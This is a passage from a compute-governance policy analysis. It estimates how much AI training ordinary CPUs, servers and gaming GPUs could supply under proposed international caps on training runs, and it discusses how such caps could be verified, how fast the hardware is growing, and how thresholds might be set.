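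A state could still power a smaller run. In the central case, China's commandeered cloud servers would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, or 4% of the average draw of Chinese data centers in 2024. Many of those servers already draw power for other work, so the added demand would be less than 0.7 gigawatts. A 10^24 FLOP training run on CPUs would draw only about 9 megawatts for 90 days, which one large data center could supply (author's calculations).

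Energy therefore makes a frontier-scale run on CPUs expensive and conspicuous, but it doesn't prevent a run that passes MIRI's limit.

### Disruption and visibility

The state could get 30% of the computing power in China's cloud servers by taking about a tenth of the machines, or some 750,000 (author's calculation), because servers with AMX are about a quarter of the total but have 80% of the 16-bit speed. It would be taking the newest machines, though, and their owners would have to fit all their other work onto the remaining servers.

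Many company servers are busy only 10% to 20% of the time, but a state could not necessarily use the rest for training. Owners keep some of that capacity for busy periods, and a program can occupy a server's memory even when its processor is idle. Training needs both for weeks. The more capacity a state takes, the more likely it is to take some that people need.

A large requisition would also be hard to keep secret, because companies, customers and thousands of technicians would know about it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer machines. The same reasoning applies to a mass seizure of company servers.

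Visibility is less of a limit on using a supercomputer or data center that the state already controls. Scher and Thiergart say that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, even inspectors inside the building would have trouble, because general-purpose hardware can do many different things and its presence reveals little about its use. Visibility therefore limits the large totals in the estimate more than the small ones.

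A state willing to break an agreement openly would have little reason to start with ordinary hardware. China's official figures imply about 2.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in September 2026. At 40% utilization, they would perform 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than 70 times the central estimate for all of China's other hardware (author's calculation). The government could take those chips under the same emergency laws. Other hardware matters mainly if inspectors have locked or removed the AI chips, or if a state wants to train a model while appearing to use its declared chips within the rules.

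### The case for leaving ordinary hardware alone

MIRI holds that most CPUs, and most GPUs outside data centers, are too weak to need monitoring for now. Scher and Thiergart, writing for themselves and not for MIRI, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They would use the US export-control definition of an advanced chip, which would exclude most CPUs and most GPUs not meant for data centers. The definition is based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker sells it for data centers.

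They are more concerned about pooling. If people could combine gaming GPUs effectively for training, they write, verification would become much harder, and monitoring those GPUs could seriously invade people's privacy. They cite cryptocurrency mining as evidence that people pool computers on a large scale. Their reassurance depends on outsiders noticing the effort, not on the hardware being too weak.

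Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the fullest case for an exemption. Their report proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to other countries how owners have used them. They would leave consumer GPUs out of this system for three main reasons:

- There are probably not enough consumer GPUs for a state to stockpile on a useful scale.
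- The larger the share that one buyer acquired, the more obvious the purchases would be.
- Recalling the GPUs that people already own would be impractical, so restricting new sales would do little to stop a determined user.

They also suggest ways to make stockpiling harder without monitoring homes. One is to require distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. Another is a small tax favoring chips with limited functions, such as those in consoles, over general-purpose chips with fast network connections.

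Their first reason, that the purchases would be visible, is the weakest. It is strong for a frontier run but much weaker when the limit is low. Training Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 7 million average gaming cards, if the cards were in data centers and sustained 22% of their peak. That is about a sixth of one year's worldwide sales, and nobody could buy that many unnoticed. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take only about 15,000 cards, or 0.04% of a year's sales (author's calculations). Aarne and Petrie accept that some users will evade their system by using small amounts of computing power, because they mainly want to govern the most powerful models.

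Ordinary hardware is also a small problem compared with unaccounted-for AI chips. In the central case, everything China could commandeer would do as much useful training as about 35,000 H100s in a normal data center (author's calculation). Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips in Epoch AI's data have unknown owners. An inspector with limited time should look for those chips first.

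### The case for worrying about it

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored computing power depends on its absolute amount, not just its share of the world's total. They are discussing existing AI chips, in reply to critics who say there is no need to find old chips because they will soon be a tiny part of that total. By that standard, China's other hardware matters because it could pass the limit in their draft in less than a day, even though it is equivalent to only a small fraction of the country's AI chips.

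AI chips are also getting harder to distinguish from other chips. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers are adding matrix circuits to CPUs to speed up AI calculations. Designers have commercial reasons to continue, because separate AI chips are harder to program and coordinating them with a CPU can cause delays. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes some gaming GPUs as potential substitutes for data-center GPUs and notes that export controls largely exempt them.

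Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals will still work if conditions get worse. They assume that developers will be able to split training among many data centers with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. An agreement would then have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even that work.

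Under their first assumption, pooling efficiency rises to about 100% for every class of data-center hardware. The central estimate for China, excluding gaming PCs, would then be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a little over twice the original estimate and about half the compute used to train Grok 4 (author's calculation). Ordinary hardware would therefore still fall short of the frontier, even under this pessimistic assumption.

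Despite their pessimism, Harack and colleagues concentrate on AI chips because these greatly outperform other hardware. They acknowledge that ordinary GPUs can do some AI work but call them less capable. Their report therefore doesn't contradict MIRI's view of ordinary hardware. Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne are also listed as authors, though this doesn't imply that they agree with every claim.

One of their verification methods does depend on the missing count of other hardware. They point out that the world has a finite amount of computing power, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less it can have left for a forbidden project. This works for AI chips, because inspectors can compare declarations with production records, but not for servers and gaming cards as long as the estimate of a country's stock can be several times too high or too low.

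### What an agreement could cover

Negotiators could close part of the gap by defining clusters by speed alone. Scher and colleagues say in their notes on the draft that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they intend the agreement to cover any cluster above the size limit whose chips could train or run AI. Under that reading, about 120 newer Intel servers in one building would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents (author's calculation). A large share of the world's data centers would need registration and monitoring, including many that have never trained a model.

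Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors who had to cover all data centers would spend most of their time on buildings with no AI chips, citing an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center power use. Some of those buildings run secret government networks, and their owners would resist inspection.

A higher limit for CPUs would be easier to enforce. A 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP on CPUs takes roughly 10,000 newer servers and 9 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Inspectors could plausibly check several hundred sites and the large supercomputers. A state could still split a run among smaller sites, but inspections would cover the places where ordinary hardware is easiest to use, without monitoring home computers.

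## How the total grows while frontier training is capped

An agreement that caps training runs sets a fixed number of FLOP, while people go on buying faster computers. A state or a private owner whose hardware falls short of a limit today may therefore reach it later without any AI accelerators. The wait depends on the size of the gap and the rate of growth:

years until crossing = log(limit ÷ present capacity) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

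Capacity here means the training the hardware could do in a fixed period, such as 90 days. If capacity is a tenth of the limit and grows by 25% a year, it reaches the limit in log 10 ÷ log 1.25 years, or about ten years. At 50% a year, it takes just under six.

### Growth by class of hardware

The computing power of a class of hardware grows when people buy more devices or when new devices are faster than the ones they replace. The table gives recent growth rates, measured in 16-bit peak speed (author's estimates from shipment data and manufacturers' specifications).

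| | Units shipped | Speed of new devices | Total for the class, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | +7% in the year to mid-2026 | +10% to +28% a year | +10% to +25% |
| Consoles | falling late in the generation | fixed until the next generation | about +10% |
| Phones | −13% in 2026 | about +20% a year (assumed) | +10% to +20% |
| PCs without gaming cards | −11% in 2026 | jumps as matrix units spread | +10% to +80% |
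| General-purpose servers | +17% in the year to mid-2026 | jumps as matrix units spread | +35% to +55% |

For gaming cards, the lower speed figure is for mid-range models, which rose from about 26 TFLOP/s in 2021 (NVIDIA's RTX 3060) to about 38 in 2025 (RTX 5060). The higher figure is for the top models, which rose from 71 TFLOP/s in 2020 (RTX 3090) to 210 in 2025 (RTX 5090).

The computing power of ordinary laptops could rise most abruptly. The graphics unit in Intel's 2024 Lunar Lake laptop chips contains matrix units, which bring its speed to 67 TOPS by Intel's rating, or about 33 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. That is more than an RTX 4060. If one in five new PCs had such a graphics unit, these machines would add about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s a year, nearly as much as the central estimate for all PCs without gaming cards (author's calculation). They would be hard to use at full speed, since their memory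 has less than a tenth of the RTX 5090's bandwidth. The separate AI units (NPUs) in laptops have also sped up, from about 11 TOPS in Intel's 2023 chips to 48 in Lunar Lake, but they are mainly for running models that have already been trained.

The server range assumes that half of the 16 million servers sold each year have AMX, at 130 to 200 TFLOP/s each. Growth will slow once most old servers have been retired.

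Weighting the middle of each range by the size of its class gives growth of about 23% a year (author's calculation). This is close to the 25% annual growth between AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023 and the central consumer total for late 2026. The calculations below use a slow rate of 10%, a middle rate of 25% and a fast rate of 50%.

### Why the growth of AI chips is the wrong rate

The total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the hardware China could commandeer grew at that rate, the amount of computation it could do in 90 days would rise from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP in under three years. At 25% a year, the same increase would take ten years (author's calculation).

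The faster rate comes from companies buying many more AI chips each year as well as better ones. Sales of gaming cards and phones are not growing rapidly. An agreement would also put new AI chips under monitoring, so they would not add to the untracked stock. The historical rates for 1986 to 2007 are also too high, because they include the spread of PCs and phones to people who had none.

### The memory shortage of 2026

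Memory has become scarce and expensive, and sales of consumer devices have suffered. In March 2026, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (Ubrani and Reith, 2026) revised the forecast fall in that year's PC shipments from 2.4% to 11.3% and forecast a 7.6% fall in tablet shipments. IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) puts the fourth-quarter fall in PC shipments at 20% and forecasts no meaningful relief before the end of 2027. IDC also expects the average PC to cost 18.3% more in 2026 than in 2025.

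The fall had not reached graphics cards by mid-2026, perhaps only because buyers were hurrying to beat price rises. IDC (2026) reported in February that PC makers were also rushing to ship machines before memory costs took full effect.

The shortage slows growth in computing power less than one might expect from the sales figures. Most growth comes from replacing old devices, so if sales fall by 11%, the yearly gain also shrinks by about 11%, from 25% to 22%. Two such years would delay a crossing by two to three months (author's calculation). The effect on training could be larger if manufacturers also put less memory in each device.

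### What chip factories would make instead

A cap on AI could speed up consumer hardware production by freeing factory capacity. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit yearly production of AI chips to replacements and modest expansion. Members could still trade other advanced chips freely among themselves. Scher and colleagues note that some AI chip processes also make phone chips. Memory manufacturers could likewise switch from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory.

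Chip area gives a rough upper bound on how much computing power a switch to gaming chips could add. An H100 chip measures 814 square millimeters and an RTX 5090 chip 750, but the H100 does more than four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimeter. If factories used all the silicon behind 2026's roughly 25 million H100-equivalents of new AI chips to make gaming chips instead, they would produce about 6 million H100-equivalents. That would add about 30% to the consumer total in the first year and raise growth from 25% to just over 50% (author's calculation).

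The real effect would probably be much smaller. For the full effect, buyers would have to take about 27 million more top-end cards a year, and they now buy about 42 million cards of all kinds. The agreement would also let companies keep running existing models, so demand for AI chips wouldn't disappear. The fast rate of 50% is therefore possible for a few years but unlikely to last.

### Crossing times

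The next table gives the wait in years (author's calculations). The private owner has one PC with an RTX 5090, replaces the card as better ones come out, and runs it at 40% of its peak. At that rate, the RTX 5090 does about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days.

| | Slow (10%) | Middle (25%) | Fast (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China reaches 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| One gaming PC reaches 10^22 FLOP in 90 days | 29 | 12 | 7 |
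| One gaming PC reaches 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 77 | 33 | 18 |
| One gaming PC reaches 16 H100-equivalents | 45 | 19 | 11 |

The row for China uses the ban proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* because China's central estimate is already far above MIRI's limit of 10^24.

China's wait would probably be longer than the formula gives, because older AI chips supply nearly half of its central total and nobody is making more of them. If 4% of those chips fail each year while everything else grows by 25%, the crossing takes about 13 years instead of ten.

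Uncertainty about present capacity matters just as much, because a threefold error shifts every date in the middle column by five years. On the high estimate, China's capacity is already above 10^27, while on the low estimate it would take 28 years to reach that level (author's calculations).

The figures for a gaming PC measure only arithmetic speed. Memory grows far more slowly, from 24 gigabytes on the top card of 2020 to 32 in 2025, or about 7% a year. At that pace, it would take more than 50 years for a single card to be able to hold a 72-billion-parameter model during training (author's calculation). A private owner would therefore reach the legal limits on computing speed long before they could train a large model on one card.

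### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods lower the FLOP needed for a given capability. They don't change when hardware crosses a legal limit in FLOP, but they do change what a run below the limit can produce. To find when hardware could match the capability of an existing model, multiply the two yearly factors:

years until matching = log(FLOP the model took ÷ present capacity) ÷ log(hardware growth × algorithmic progress)

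Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, in which the FLOP needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six, also from a 2024 study, so both figures may come from the same study.

Catching up with an existing model may be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares earlier frontier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, though the paper describes this method as quite unreliable because it has little data. A state trying to reproduce an existing model would be catching up in this sense, and could use published methods or train on a larger model's answers.

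The table shows how many years it would take before a 90-day training run could match Grok 4, if hardware grows by 25% a year (author's calculations).

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | China | UK | One gaming PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 19 | 61 |
| 1.2-fold | 4 | 11 | 33 |
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 3 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 0.8 | 2 | 7 |

Algorithms matter far more than hardware here. At the historical threefold rate, they account for more than four-fifths of the combined progress.

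Better training algorithms also reduce the safety margin in MIRI's limit. Grok 4 took 500 times as much training compute as MIRI's draft allows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in under six years (author's calculation). A private owner could try such a run in secret on 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to escape registration, though any unapproved run above 10^22 FLOP would be illegal. The run would take two years, according to the commentary on Article V on the book website If Anyone Builds It. Faster chips would make the cluster cheaper but wouldn't shorten the run, because the registration threshold limits the cluster's total computing speed.

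The times for a single PC are probably too short, because small training runs benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over about a decade, new methods may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement it gives for hardware. At 2023 levels of compute, it estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. An RTX 5090 can do 10^16 FLOP in two minutes, so a 90-day run on one falls between that scale and the frontier.

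Progress has also been uneven. The same paper attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. That is a factor of about 350 (author's calculation), while Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.2. Whichever estimate is closer, a yearly average is a poor forecast if most progress comes from a few inventions. The next one could arrive in the first year of an agreement or not for a decade.

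### Could an agreement slow research?

MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes training much more efficient, as well as research into training across scattered machines. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques. The training limits would also slow this research, because researchers could no longer test new methods at the scale where the largest gains appear.

The 1.2-fold row in the table applies if these measures stop most progress. No precedent supports that number. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on new approaches without being noticed. They also warn that AI systems that can automate AI research could find efficient algorithms faster, which would make up for limits on hardware. Restrictions that begin after such systems exist would have to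 control how people use them, as well as what people train.

The drafters would rather restrict research than monitor home computers. They argue that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the threefold trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try.

### Lowering the thresholds

The draft allows its limits to change. Its technical body would test models from declared training runs to see what a given number of FLOP can now achieve. Its director could immediately lower the FLOP limits or the cluster size if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it. Review conferences would take place every three years.

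The website's commentary already suggests that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. According to a footnote to *Article II*, 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but is likely still safe for some time. Eight H100-equivalents are about 38 PCs with an RTX 5090, or 200 average gaming PCs. The lower limit would affect more studios and internet cafés, but hardly any homes.

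If the minimum cluster size for monitoring were lowered to keep pace with better algorithms, monitoring would soon extend to home computers. Scher and colleagues calculate that this minimum would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep the same control over capabilities. Over the three years between review conferences, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6, which is three PCs with an RTX 5090 or 15 average gaming PCs. After four years, it would be a single RTX 5090 (author's calculations). Enforcement would also get harder, since clusters below 100 H100s are likely to be difficult to find even now, according to the commentary.

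### Defining clusters by speed or memory

A definition based on speed covers new kinds of hardware automatically, but it also covers more ordinary machines each year. A memory limit would take longer to cover gaming cards. It takes 40 RTX 5090s to reach the 1,280 gigabytes in MIRI's newer definition, and if memory per card grows 7% a year, a single card would reach it in about 55 years. At the middle growth rate for speed, a single card would pass the speed limit in 19 years (author's calculations).

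The memory limit would burden different users than the speed limit. Apple sold a 2025 version of its Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, which the processor and graphics unit share. Three of them would exceed the memory limit if shared memory counts, although they are far too slow to exceed the speed limit. People buy such machines to edit video or to run AI models privately. The memory limit applies only to accelerators, so it would not cover ordinary servers unless negotiators extended it to main memory.

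### Limiting new consumer chips

Article VIII of the draft would restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The draft counts GPUs and NPUs as AI chips, so the article, read literally, would freeze the design of gaming cards and of the AI units in phones. The commentary mentions a narrower option of restricting research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently if it threatens verification.

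A freeze would take years to have its full effect, because people would still replace old cards with the latest permitted ones. In Steam's January 2026 survey, RTX 50 series cards were about 1.7 times as fast as the average card. If everyone owned such cards, the total computing power of gaming cards would rise by about 70% and then level off (author's calculation). Gamers, animators and scientists would keep what they have but couldn't get anything faster than the latest permitted cards. The draft's separate restriction on better chip manufacturing would also hold back phones and laptops.

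Manufacturers could instead slow down only the operations that training needs. NVIDIA tried something similar in 2021, when it roughly halved the speed at which new gaming cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally removed the limit on one model through a test version of its driver software, and by 2022 mining software had fully bypassed it. A limit built into the circuits would be harder to remove, but it would also slow the AI features that many games now use to sharpen their images.

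These limits on consumer chips would do little to stop a state, because gaming PCs supply only about 1% of China's central total. Leaving matrix units out of new server CPUs would be better targeted, since servers with AMX supply 80% of the world's 16-bit server capacity. Websites and databases would run almost as well without the matrix units. Companies that run AI models on CPUs would have to accept slower service or rent AI chips in monitored data centers.
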